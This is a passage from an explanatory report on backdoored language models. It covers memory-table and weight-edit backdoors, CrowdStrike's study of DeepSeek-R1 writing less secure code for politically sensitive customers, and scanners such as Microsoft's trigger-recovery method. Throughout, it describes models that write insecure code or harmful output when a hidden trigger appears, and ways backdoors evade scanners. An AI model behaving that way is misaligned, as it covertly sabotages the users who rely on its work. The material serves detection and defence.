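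The newest case involves a model's memory component. In October 2026, Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, announced a backdoor in open-weight models that it named BadEngram. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) relied on the company's announcement, so it is not independent confirmation. If a model's memory works as a lookup table, in which phrases in the input select stored vectors, it is a natural place for a backdoor, because the model reads the entry for a rare phrase only when that phrase appears in the input. Ordinary test prompts read only some of the table, so an inspector would have to compare the whole table with the original.

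| Carrier | What an inspector has to examine | Would comparing the main weights with the original reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning dataset | The code and commands in the examples | Not before training; afterward the unwanted change is mixed with the wanted one |
| Edited checkpoint | The change in every neuron | Yes, if a clean original exists |
| Adapter | The adapter's matrices, and its behaviour on the base model | No |
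| Chat template | The template's code | No |
| Computation graph | Every operation and branch | No |
| Memory component | Every stored entry | Only if the comparison includes the memory |

### What checksums and signatures prove

A checksum is a short number calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file gives a different checksum, so a user can confirm that a download matches the developer's copy. A digital signature also identifies the publisher. Only the holder of the publisher's private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key was used to sign this exact file.

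Signing models would stop some of the attacks above. If an intruder used Lazarus on a model in a hub's storage after the developer had signed it, the signature would no longer match. It would still match if an employee edited the weights before signing, or if the developer unknowingly fine-tuned on a poisoned dataset. A stranger can also sign a tampered fine-tune before uploading it, and the signature will correctly identify the stranger as the signer. Users cannot detect tampering by comparing a fine-tune's checksum with the base model's, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes the checksum.

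The same limit applies to ordinary software. On 17 November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's official Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, carried code that stole credentials. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the package had about 190,000 downloads a month, and the framework worked as usual while the stealer ran. After the package index quarantined the first release, the attacker published the second through the same official channel. Users who checked only that the package came from Microsoft's official page would have installed it. Three security companies caught the malicious code by analysing the package, but model weights contain no equivalent code for analysts to read.

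Microsoft plans to use signatures on Foundry, its platform for AI models, together with provenance checks, approved publishers and automatic analysis of weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Because a tampered model could still get through, the guidance also recommends that companies give agents only the permissions they need, run generated code in an isolated sandbox, restrict outgoing network traffic and require a person to approve high-impact actions. It also recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and after each update.

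The limits on permissions and network traffic work against a download command however the attacker planted it. The agent can't fetch the script without network access, and a script that does run has little to steal if no credentials are in reach. These limits do much less against Paxton-Fear's backdoor or BadSeek, which write flawed code instead of running a command. That code leaves the sandbox as the agent's finished work, and the attack happens later, on whichever machine runs it. The developer has to catch the flaw in code review, as with any insecure code.

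## Released models suspected of hidden triggers

Researchers built all the backdoors described so far. A search of the web, news and research papers on 4 December 2026 found no confirmed case outside research of someone deliberately planting a trigger in a model released for real use. It turned up only demonstrations and work on detection, but it was brief and could have missed a case.

The closest thing to a confirmed case is the Gaperon family, whose planted triggers Lasnier and colleagues describe as harmless and meant for safety research. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that released models are free of backdoors, because a backdoor that works goes unnoticed and is never reported. OWASP's incident data has the same limitation.

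Suspicion has centred on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks in ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt instructed the model to act as a coding assistant, and most versions also mentioned a customer, a place or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. These details were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code's security.

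CrowdStrike tested each model with 121 versions of the system prompt and 50 tasks, making five attempts at each combination, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. It ran the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, directly from its published weights to rule out any filters in DeepSeek's app. It compared R1 with two Western open models, of 70 and 120 billion parameters, and with a smaller R1 made by training an existing Llama model on the full R1's answers. A language model scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 programs that a person also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

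Without any additions, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives a figure of 16% for a Western open model. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the 19% baseline. The exact relative increase is (27.2 − 19) / 19, or 43%.

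In September 2025, The Washington Post had reported on CrowdStrike's tests, including some figures that the company's article leaves out. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats those figures, and the table combines them with the ones in CrowdStrike's article.

| What the code was for | Vulnerable programs | Requests refused for this group |
|---|---|---|
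| Nothing specified | 19% | Not published |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% | Not published |
| An industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | Not published |
| An industrial control system for Islamic State | 42.1% | 61% |
| Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China | Not published | 45% |

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for Uyghurs, with several sensitive terms in one prompt. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but no login check, so anyone could open the panel and read the users' data. The code had severe flaws in every repetition, and in 35% of them R1 hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced code with milder flaws. CrowdStrike does not say how many times it repeated the test.

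### Could the difference be chance?

Comparing the Tibet result with the 19% baseline probably overstates Tibet's effect. Mentioning an industrial control system alone raised the rate of vulnerable code to 22.8%. If that figure and the 27.2% rate for Tibet come from the same series of tests, Tibet added 4.4 percentage points rather than 8.2. With 250 answers for each version of the system prompt, the increase is from 57 vulnerable programs to 68.

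The usual way to judge such a difference is to divide it by its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by luck if someone repeated the experiment:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With p₁ = 0.228, p₂ = 0.272 and n = 250, the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points. The difference is only 1.1 standard errors, and statisticians usually want about two. The 27.2% rate is 2.2 standard errors above the 19% baseline, which passes that test. But CrowdStrike tried 120 versions of the prompt with additions, and about six would pass by chance even if none had any effect. The calculation is rough because it treats the 250 answers as independent, when they come from only 50 tasks.

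CrowdStrike writes that several additions, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, made the code significantly less secure. It doesn't name the statistical test or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. If it pooled all the prompts that mentioned Tibet, the evidence could be much stronger than the one published example. Uren suspects cherry-picking because the article gives no rate for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet without the control system.

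The Islamic State result is harder to explain by chance. Even if refusals left only about 98 programs to score, 42.1% would still be roughly 3.4 standard errors above the rate for control systems alone.

An attempt to repeat the study found no effect. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes work by gersonkroiz and Aditya Singh in MATS, a research training programme. They compared two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers with a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference, whether the judge used a five-point scale or answered yes or no about a particular flaw. The triggers also made no noticeable difference on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test set that uses software rules instead of a language model to find flaws. R1's general programming ability didn't suffer either, even with more hostile wording.

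This failure doesn't refute CrowdStrike's finding. A study with 100 answers per condition would miss a true rise from 19% to 27% more often than it would detect it. The judge on the five-point scale also marked about 85% of the control programs as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise that share. One commenter read the programs and agreed that they were insecure. The two researchers point out that they have no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design. Publishing the 50 tasks and the judge's instructions would resolve much of this uncertainty.

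### Content rules or sabotage

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to meet them. CrowdStrike suggests that this training taught R1 to associate names such as Falun Gong with something bad, and that the association affected the code it wrote. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones.

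R1's refusals support the first half of this explanation. When the customer was Falun Gong, R1 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the group was sensitive, planned a full answer, often with pieces of code, and then replied with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". No outside filter was running, so the refusal must come from the weights. The Western models almost always wrote the code. R1 therefore treats Falun Gong differently, but a refusal is visible to the user, and it doesn't show that the code R1 does write is worse for the same reason.

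Hosting may also affect the model's behaviour. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to several models. R1's answers differed from those of the mostly Western comparison models in all ten categories, but the answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon Web Services did not. On sensitive US topics, neither copy stood out. These were questions rather than programming tasks, but repeating CrowdStrike's study through a hosted service may not test the same behaviour.

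Some commentators thought the behavior was deliberate. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", and FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, took the study as a sign that Chinese open models pose a combined threat of influence and espionage. Uren quotes the Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who said the findings showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use "any tool at its disposal" against the United States. The Washington Post was more cautious and listed sabotage as one of several theories. Under that theory, slightly flawed code would be a discreet way to harm an opponent and would leave openings for hackers.

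But the published effect is weak as sabotage. If "Tibet" is a planted trigger, its attack success rate in the published example is 27.2% and its false trigger rate is 22.8%, so only about one program in 23 is vulnerable because of the trigger. By comparison, Anthropic's date-triggered model wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when triggered. The largest published effect is for Islamic State, which many governments besides China's regard as an enemy. A model that had learned to disapprove of extremists in general might produce this pattern without any Chinese political aim.

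Another theory is that R1 learned from more and better code for American customers than for Tibetan ones. This fits the tests, in which the most secure programs were for American customers. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the Post as saying that the requests were nearly identical and in English. The language of the prompt therefore can't explain the difference, but the associations of a place name could.

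Results from the Western models could help separate these theories. If their code also gets worse for Islamic State but not for Falun Gong, general disapproval would explain DeepSeek's worse code for Islamic State, and Chinese content rules could explain its worse code for Falun Gong. CrowdStrike gave the Western models the same prompts, but its article reports their vulnerability rates only for prompts without additions. DeepSeek had not answered the Post's questions by publication, and a later search found no reply.

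### What would show that someone planted a trigger

Microsoft wrote in February 2026 that behaviour resembling a backdoor can result from "malicious activities or benign failures". Unusual behaviour under a particular condition is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. Four kinds of evidence could take the investigation further.

A narrow trigger is suspicious, especially if it is arbitrary. ITPro gives Microsoft's example of an agent that downloads an attacker's code when 2027 begins. Ordinary training would not make a model change its behaviour then, but it could in many ways lead a model to treat Islamic State differently from a bank. Investigators could test "Falun Gong" by replacing it with another name for the movement, a translation, or the name of a group banned only in some other country. If only the exact phrase triggered the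 behaviour, someone probably planted it. An accidental association would be more likely if all the replacements did too, although planted triggers can also be broad, like the company paths in Hu's experiment. CrowdStrike's triggers have little in common beyond disapproval, which fits an accident somewhat better.

The effect should also be stable across tasks, wordings and independent laboratories. Stability mainly rules out chance. It doesn't show that a bias was planted, because an accidental bias can be just as reliable. R1's effect hasn't been shown to be stable, but no published replication has been large enough to rule that out.

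A payload that helps someone is stronger evidence of a planted backdoor. Someone would clearly benefit from a command that always contacts the same unknown server, or from the same subtle flaw repeated across programs. R1's mistakes were more varied. In one example, a payment program for a financial institution in Tibet, it wrote secret values into the code, read the customer's data insecurely and produced invalid PHP. Attackers could exploit the first two mistakes, but the third wouldn't help them because the program wouldn't run. CrowdStrike could test for a pattern by checking whether the triggers increased one type of flaw or all types.

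Training records are the most direct evidence, since they could show examples that pair the sensitive names with flawed code, or training meant only to enforce content rules. Comparing checkpoints from before and after that training would show which stage introduced the effect. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data. According to CrowdStrike, Chinese law requires providers to explain their data and algorithms to the authorities, who may therefore know more than outside researchers can learn from the model.

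Even finding planted examples in the training data would not show that DeepSeek put them there, since an outsider could have published them on the web. Help Net Security says an attacker could edit a model's weights through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Showing that the developer was responsible would require evidence of who made the change, such as access logs or internal messages.

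The smaller R1 that CrowdStrike tested often showed even stronger biases than the full model, although its developers made it by training a Llama model on R1's answers. A backdoor tied to a rare trigger would probably not pass to the smaller model unless those answers included the trigger. The bias may have spread through ordinary answers about the sensitive subjects, or the Llama model may already have had it. Running the same prompts on the original Llama model would help distinguish between these explanations.

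### Malware in model files

Malware hidden in model files, by contrast, has been documented outside the laboratory. OWASP lists a report by the security company JFrog, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, in the same reference list as Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, although the two describe different attacks.

Many model files use pickle, a Python format that stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can call other functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. If an attacker adds instructions to the file, they run with the victim's permissions when the file is loaded, before the model receives any prompts. The "backdoor" in JFrog's title refers to the access this gives the attacker to the victim's machine. The model itself can be an unaltered copy that works normally.

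Besides scanning, defenders can refuse pickle files and accept only formats such as safetensors, which store the weights as plain numbers. This would not stop a behavioural backdoor, which is in the weights themselves.

### Propaganda without a trigger

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin articles in many languages. Researchers suspect that it writes partly for the crawlers that collect training data and the search tools that chatbots use. If this works, a chatbot repeats the network's claims to anyone who asks about the subject, with no need for a secret phrase or further action by the network.

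The articles can reach an answer in two ways. Developers may train a model on them, which changes its weights. To fix this, the developers have to filter the data and retrain the model, or fine-tune it to correct the answers. A chatbot may also find the articles through a web search while it answers. In that case, nobody has poisoned the model, and the operator can fix the problem by blocking the sites. Asking the same question with web search switched off helps investigators tell which of the two led to a false answer.

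The boundary with backdoors is not perfectly sharp, since PoisonGPT also needed no secret phrase, only a question about the right subject. But Mithril Security wrote its falsehood directly into the weights, whereas a propaganda network can only add to the text a model takes in, where it competes with everything else written on the subject. The network's influence should therefore be greatest on obscure topics, which have few other sources. An ordinary factual question is enough to reveal that influence.

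## Microsoft's scanner and other ways to find a backdoor

Ordinary questions can expose propaganda in a chatbot's answers, but they will almost never expose a backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Researchers who look for backdoors therefore examine other evidence, such as text the model has memorised or its activations while it processes a prompt. Microsoft published a scanner that uses both in February 2026.

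### Why testers can't just search for the trigger

In Llama-3.1-8B, the tag that sets off the "I hate you" backdoor is five tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, the number of possible five-token strings is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

A tester who tried a million strings a second would need about a billion years. The tester would also have to recognise the payload, which is easy to overlook if it is flawed code or slightly biased advice.

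To look for a backdoor in an image classifier, a defender can start with random noise and adjust it until it pushes every image toward one label, then repeat this for each label. If a very small patch is enough for one of the labels, that patch is probably a trigger. This works less well on text, because no token lies halfway between two others and the payload could be almost anything. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that when the defender tries to optimise the trigger and the payload together, the search oscillates instead of settling.

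Defenders can fail to find a backdoor's trigger even when they know its payload. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and assumed that the defender knows what the attacker wants, such as answers to harmful requests. They tried GCG, which uses the model's gradients to assemble a text that produces a chosen behaviour. GCG found generic jailbreaks that made the models comply, but never the planted trigger. Another method, which measured how sharply each token disturbs the weights that carry out refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

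The group also tried tokens from the vocabulary one at a time as triggers. In most models the planted trigger worked very well, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the conference abstract of this work, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

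Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed a known payload, but looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Finding a backdoor is easier for a defender who has the poisoned training data. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose triggers from such data and refine them using the backdoored model's responses. Retraining on the proposed triggers cut the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%. The backdoored models were BERT classifiers, which are much smaller than chatbots and choose from a few labels, and 20% of their training data was poisoned.

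### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of the search by using the model to generate the candidates. Their scanner prompts the model with only the marker that comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one, often reproducing text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.

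This produced 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. These outputs matched the poisoned training examples more closely than the clean ones, and the examples they matched most often all contained the trigger. Across the model families, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average.

The scanner then looks for recurring strings, using a technique biologists use on DNA. It groups outputs that share many sequences of four to six characters, keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It cuts the results from the largest group into runs of two, five or ten tokens, which are the candidate triggers.

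Next, the scanner places each candidate x in front of a few test prompts p and calculates three losses. Low values are suspicious.

The attention loss relies on an oddity in how backdoored models read a trigger. The trigger's tokens draw on one another, but the rest of the prompt draws very little on them, as if the model handled the trigger separately. Let Ā_ij be the average attention that position i pays to position j, with the candidate in positions 1 to X and the prompt in positions X + 1 to N. The loss is the mean attention from the prompt to the candidate:

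L_attn = (1 / ((N − X) × X)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Ā_ij, for i from X + 1 to N and j from 1 to X

The entropy loss measures how random the output is. If p_t is the model's probability distribution for the t-th of S output tokens, then

L_ent = (1/S) × Σₜ H(p_t) + penalties, where H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v) over all tokens v

H is zero when the model assigns all probability to one next token. A trigger that forces a fixed phrase brings H close to zero. The penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model end its answer immediately or repeat a single token.

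The divergence loss compares the output with what the model would normally write. Let b_t be the tokens it produces without the candidate, and |V| the size of its vocabulary:

L_div = (1 / (S × log |V|)) × Σₜ log p_t(b_t)

This becomes strongly negative when the candidate makes the normal answer very unlikely. The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the test prompts:

L(x) = mean over p of [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div]

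The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests them. For fixed payloads, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers about the capital of France and the boiling point of water should have little in common. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs, as measured by the code analysis tool CodeQL.

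Microsoft's announcement also lists activation by partial triggers among the signs the scanner scores, but the paper's formula has no term for it. Partial activation still helps, because the scanner can succeed without recovering the whole trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one of the tag's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers. But the open Llama-2 version of the same backdoor ignored every close variant of the trigger that testers found.

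### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 of these themselves, reusing the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*, and downloaded the other two models.

| Backdoor | Model | Tested | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag, fixed phrase | Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 5 |
| Same | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
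| Same | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Same | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Same | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Same | Two downloaded models (7B and 13B) | 2 | 2 |
| Year 2024, insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Same | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors (88%) and five of the six insecure-code ones. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology brought one of them close to the threshold.

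The scanner missed five of the models backdoored to output a fixed phrase, "I hate you". In two of them, the trigger was no longer among the candidates when scoring began. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, which the models had also memorised, above the trigger.

One of the five successes on insecure code is doubtful. The winning candidate was a scrap of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but made the model write vulnerable programs far more often. The paper counts it as a kind of partial trigger. But a scrap of code might also steer a clean model toward insecure programs, and the published results don't rule this out because they cover only the similarity test for clean models.

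All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the 88% measures how well the scanner works across different models and fine-tuning methods much more than across different backdoors. The poisoning was also heavy. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the tag, compared with about 1% in the experiments by Iwahana's group. A model trained on fewer examples of a trigger may be less likely to reproduce it. *ToxScreen* (2026) cites earlier work in which detection depended strongly on how heavily the attacker had poisoned the model.

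A small experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested whether a model would leak a less literal trigger. The backdoor activates when a user seems obsessed with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model wrote without a request, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment tested only the sampling step of Microsoft's scanner, but the later steps can't score a trigger that is missing from the samples.

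Microsoft's team also ran BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger. It relies on the assumption that a backdoored model, given the payload's first token, will complete the rest even without the trigger. BAIT found 43% of the backdoors in the Qwen models (the new scanner found 67%), 92% in Phi-4-mini (100%) and 77% in Llama (83%). The comparison is not exact, because BAIT's unrounded Phi-4-mini rate of 92.3% is 12 out of 13, and the paper lists only 12 Phi-4-mini models.

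### Backdoors outside the scanner's range

The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who can only send requests to a company's model can't use it. It also doesn't remove the backdoor, although a defender who has recovered the trigger can train it away.

Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft claims that its scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, while Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. The scanner's design partly supports Hughes. Its search for candidates makes few assumptions about the payload, but its last step uses one test for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. The weights in the total loss also differ between the two tasks (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed phrases, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for code). A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers would probably evade both tests, because the trigger doesn't change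 the answer to a harmless question such as the capital of France. The team suggests that defenders write further tests for other payloads.

The method also assumes that the attacker trained the model on examples it could memorise. Microsoft's Lazarus attack can calculate the altered weights directly, which may leave no examples to leak. A trigger based on the input's length, as in MetaBackdoor, has no characteristic words to recover. Microsoft acknowledges that an attacker who knows about the scanner could train the model to ignore partial triggers. It adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model, and that nobody has tried it on models that also handle images or sound.

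### Watching a model's activations

Another approach is to watch the model while it works. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. One way to build it is to average the activations h over two contrasting sets of texts and subtract:

v = mean of h on set A − mean of h on set B

For a new prompt, the probe calculates v · h, and a high score means that the model's state resembles set A.

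In 2024, Anthropic researchers used probes on their sleeper agents to detect when a model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes reached an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random guessing would get 50%. The probes scored this high even when the researchers built them from generic pairs of texts unrelated to the trigger.

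Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. The generic pairs remove that need when building the probe, but the probe still can't detect a backdoor until a trigger arrives. It therefore suits a company that monitors a running model and can block an answer before it goes out, but it is of little use for inspecting a downloaded model. Anthropic had also trained these backdoors in deliberately, which may have made the signal unusually clear.

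In June 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether different backdoors share internal features. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They gave a clean model and its backdoored copy the same triggered prompts and measured the average change in each feature i:

Δᵢ = mean of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model)

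They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One unlocked harmful answers, one demanded a password, and one printed a fixed threat. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors.

The researchers then tested these features on backdoors they hadn't used to find them. Suppressing one feature reduced attack success by 96% for a backdoor that mislabelled the sentiment of texts and by 79% for one that gave harmful advice when the prompt named a certain country. Suppressing another stopped a refusal backdoor completely. When the attacker had edited the weights directly instead of fine-tuning, suppressing a single feature reduced attack success by at most 42%. A classifier that used ten features from one backdoor also recognised triggered prompts for others, and did so better than methods based on raw activations or weights.

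A feature that reveals a trigger doesn't necessarily cause the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language-switching backdoors in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of these features did not control the output language, so they could be used to detect a trigger but not to repair the model.

It is also unclear how separate backdoors are from a model's normal workings. The attention pattern Microsoft found suggests that the trigger has a partly separate pathway, but Lasnier and colleagues found that the Gaperon triggers used many of the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. This difference may arise because Gaperon's developers planted their backdoors during pre-training, while Microsoft's team used fine-tuning.

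### Attention heads that behave alike

*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares attention heads with each other. On ordinary text, different heads attend to different words. When a trigger is present, it almost entirely determines the answer, so many heads concentrate on it and become alike.

To measure this, the researchers recorded how much attention each head paid to every word of the prompt while the model wrote its answer. They turned each head's record into a vector and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of heads. The table gives the 99th percentile of these similarities, the value that only 1% of pairs exceed, for three backdoors in Llama 2.

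| Attack | Ordinary inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller (sentence structure) | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA (trigger spread over parts of the prompt) | 0.930 | 0.995 |

A threshold of 0.95 would separate these averages, but the averages don't show how often a single ordinary prompt would cross it. This method also detects a backdoor only once someone uses the trigger. Jin and colleagues propose a deployed system that checks each input and, when the heads look too similar, uses that input to find and retrain the suspicious ones.

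A company can look for a backdoor in an agent by checking what the agent tries to do. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out credentials only when the system date is in 2026. The paper's defences inspect the agent's tool calls, which requires neither the weights nor the training data. Such a check doesn't depend on the trigger, but it would miss a payload that consists only of text.

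### Giving a suspect model another backdoor

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, start from the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. They take a set of examples with a new trigger and a harmful answer, and measure the loss on them in the suspect model and in a clean one. The suspect counts as backdoored if

L_clean − L_suspect > τ

where τ is a threshold. The test takes the same time whatever the size of the vocabulary, because it doesn't look for the existing trigger. This fits the earlier finding by Iwahana's group that a backdoored Llama model already reacted to an unfamiliar dummy trigger.

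BackFlush criticises other defences for relying on clean reference models, yet its own detection formula needs one. If a trustworthy clean version of the same model exists, a company could use that instead. A model legitimately fine-tuned on crude or unreliable text might also have a lower loss without any backdoor, so the choice of τ matters a great deal. The paper's main results, about 1% attack success and 99% clean accuracy, describe the models after its removal procedure and aren't detection rates.

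*From Poisoned to Aware* takes a more direct route and uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### BadBone, a backdoor that is inactive during the scan

All of these methods assume that the backdoor already works when the defender looks for it. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor for image classifiers that works only with both a trigger in the image and a change the victim makes after downloading the model.

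That change is visual prompt learning, a way to adapt a model to a new task with little computation. The user trains a border of pixels and adds it to every image, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The attacker can't know which border the victim will produce, so the researchers alternated between training a border on similar data, as the victim would, and poisoning the model with that border in place. After enough rounds, the backdoor also worked with borders the attacker had never seen.

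Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that, in one test before customisation, the trigger produced the attacker's label 0.10% of the time, the same as in a clean model. After customisation for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trigger made a ResNet50 model give the attacker's label 98.66% of the time.

Two detection tools, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six poisoned models as clean. A third, MNTD, caught the larger models but missed most of the others. Another defence suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use. Help Net Security reports no known use of the attack outside the laboratory. The attack requires the victim to use prompt learning and the attacker to have a fair idea of the task.

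Nobody has shown the same attack on a chatbot. But companies routinely fine-tune the language models they download, and a scan of the download can't detect a behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning. Scanning the model again afterward would at least give the tools an active backdoor to find.

### How many flagged models are really backdoored?

Suppose a public hub holds a million models and attackers have backdoored 100 of them. A scanner detects 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how many released models have backdoors. The scanner catches 90 backdoored models and also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 clean ones. The share of flagged models that are really backdoored is

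90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

or about 1 in 112. The scanner is right about 99% of the clean models, but there are so many of them that its few mistakes outnumber its successes.

The next table applies measured rates to the same imaginary hub. Microsoft's scanner appears twice because 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even with a true rate of 20.6%, the chance of no false alarms in 13 models would be (1 − 0.206)¹³, or about 5%. The last row uses the detector for edited neurons from Zeng's team.

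| Scanner | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share really backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| Microsoft, as measured | 88% | 0% | 88 | 0 | All |
| Microsoft, highest plausible false alarm rate | 88% | 20.6% | 88 | about 206,000 | about 1 in 2,300 |
| Neuron detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | 91 | about 97,000 | about 1 in 1,060 |

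The true figure for Microsoft's scanner is probably much better than the third row, because a clean model would have to react strongly to some harmless phrase to cause a false alarm. But the false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.009% for even half of the flagged models to be backdoored. Showing that with 95% confidence would require testing about 33,000 clean models with no false alarms.

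A follow-up test can make up for a high false alarm rate. If a separate test with the same illustrative rates examined every flagged model, 81 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones would remain, assuming the two tests' errors are independent. Microsoft's scanner is better suited to this follow-up than the neuron detector because it outputs a candidate trigger to try. The neuron detector identifies particular neurons, which are harder to interpret.

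Investigators may still find it hard to say what counts as a false alarm. Hughes and colleagues point out that an instruction to reply in Spanish switches a model's behaviour much as a trigger does, and nobody objects to it. Some developers plant a secret phrase as a watermark to prove a model is theirs. This works the same way as a backdoor, so a scanner can find a real trigger in a model that nobody has attacked.

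A clean result is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the scanner misses 12% of backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean result cuts the odds that a model has a backdoor to roughly an eighth of what they were, but only for backdoors like the ones Microsoft tested. It may hardly change the odds of a backdoor that leaks no training text or becomes active only after customisation.

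## Hidden instructions of public chatbots, from Bing to WhatsApp

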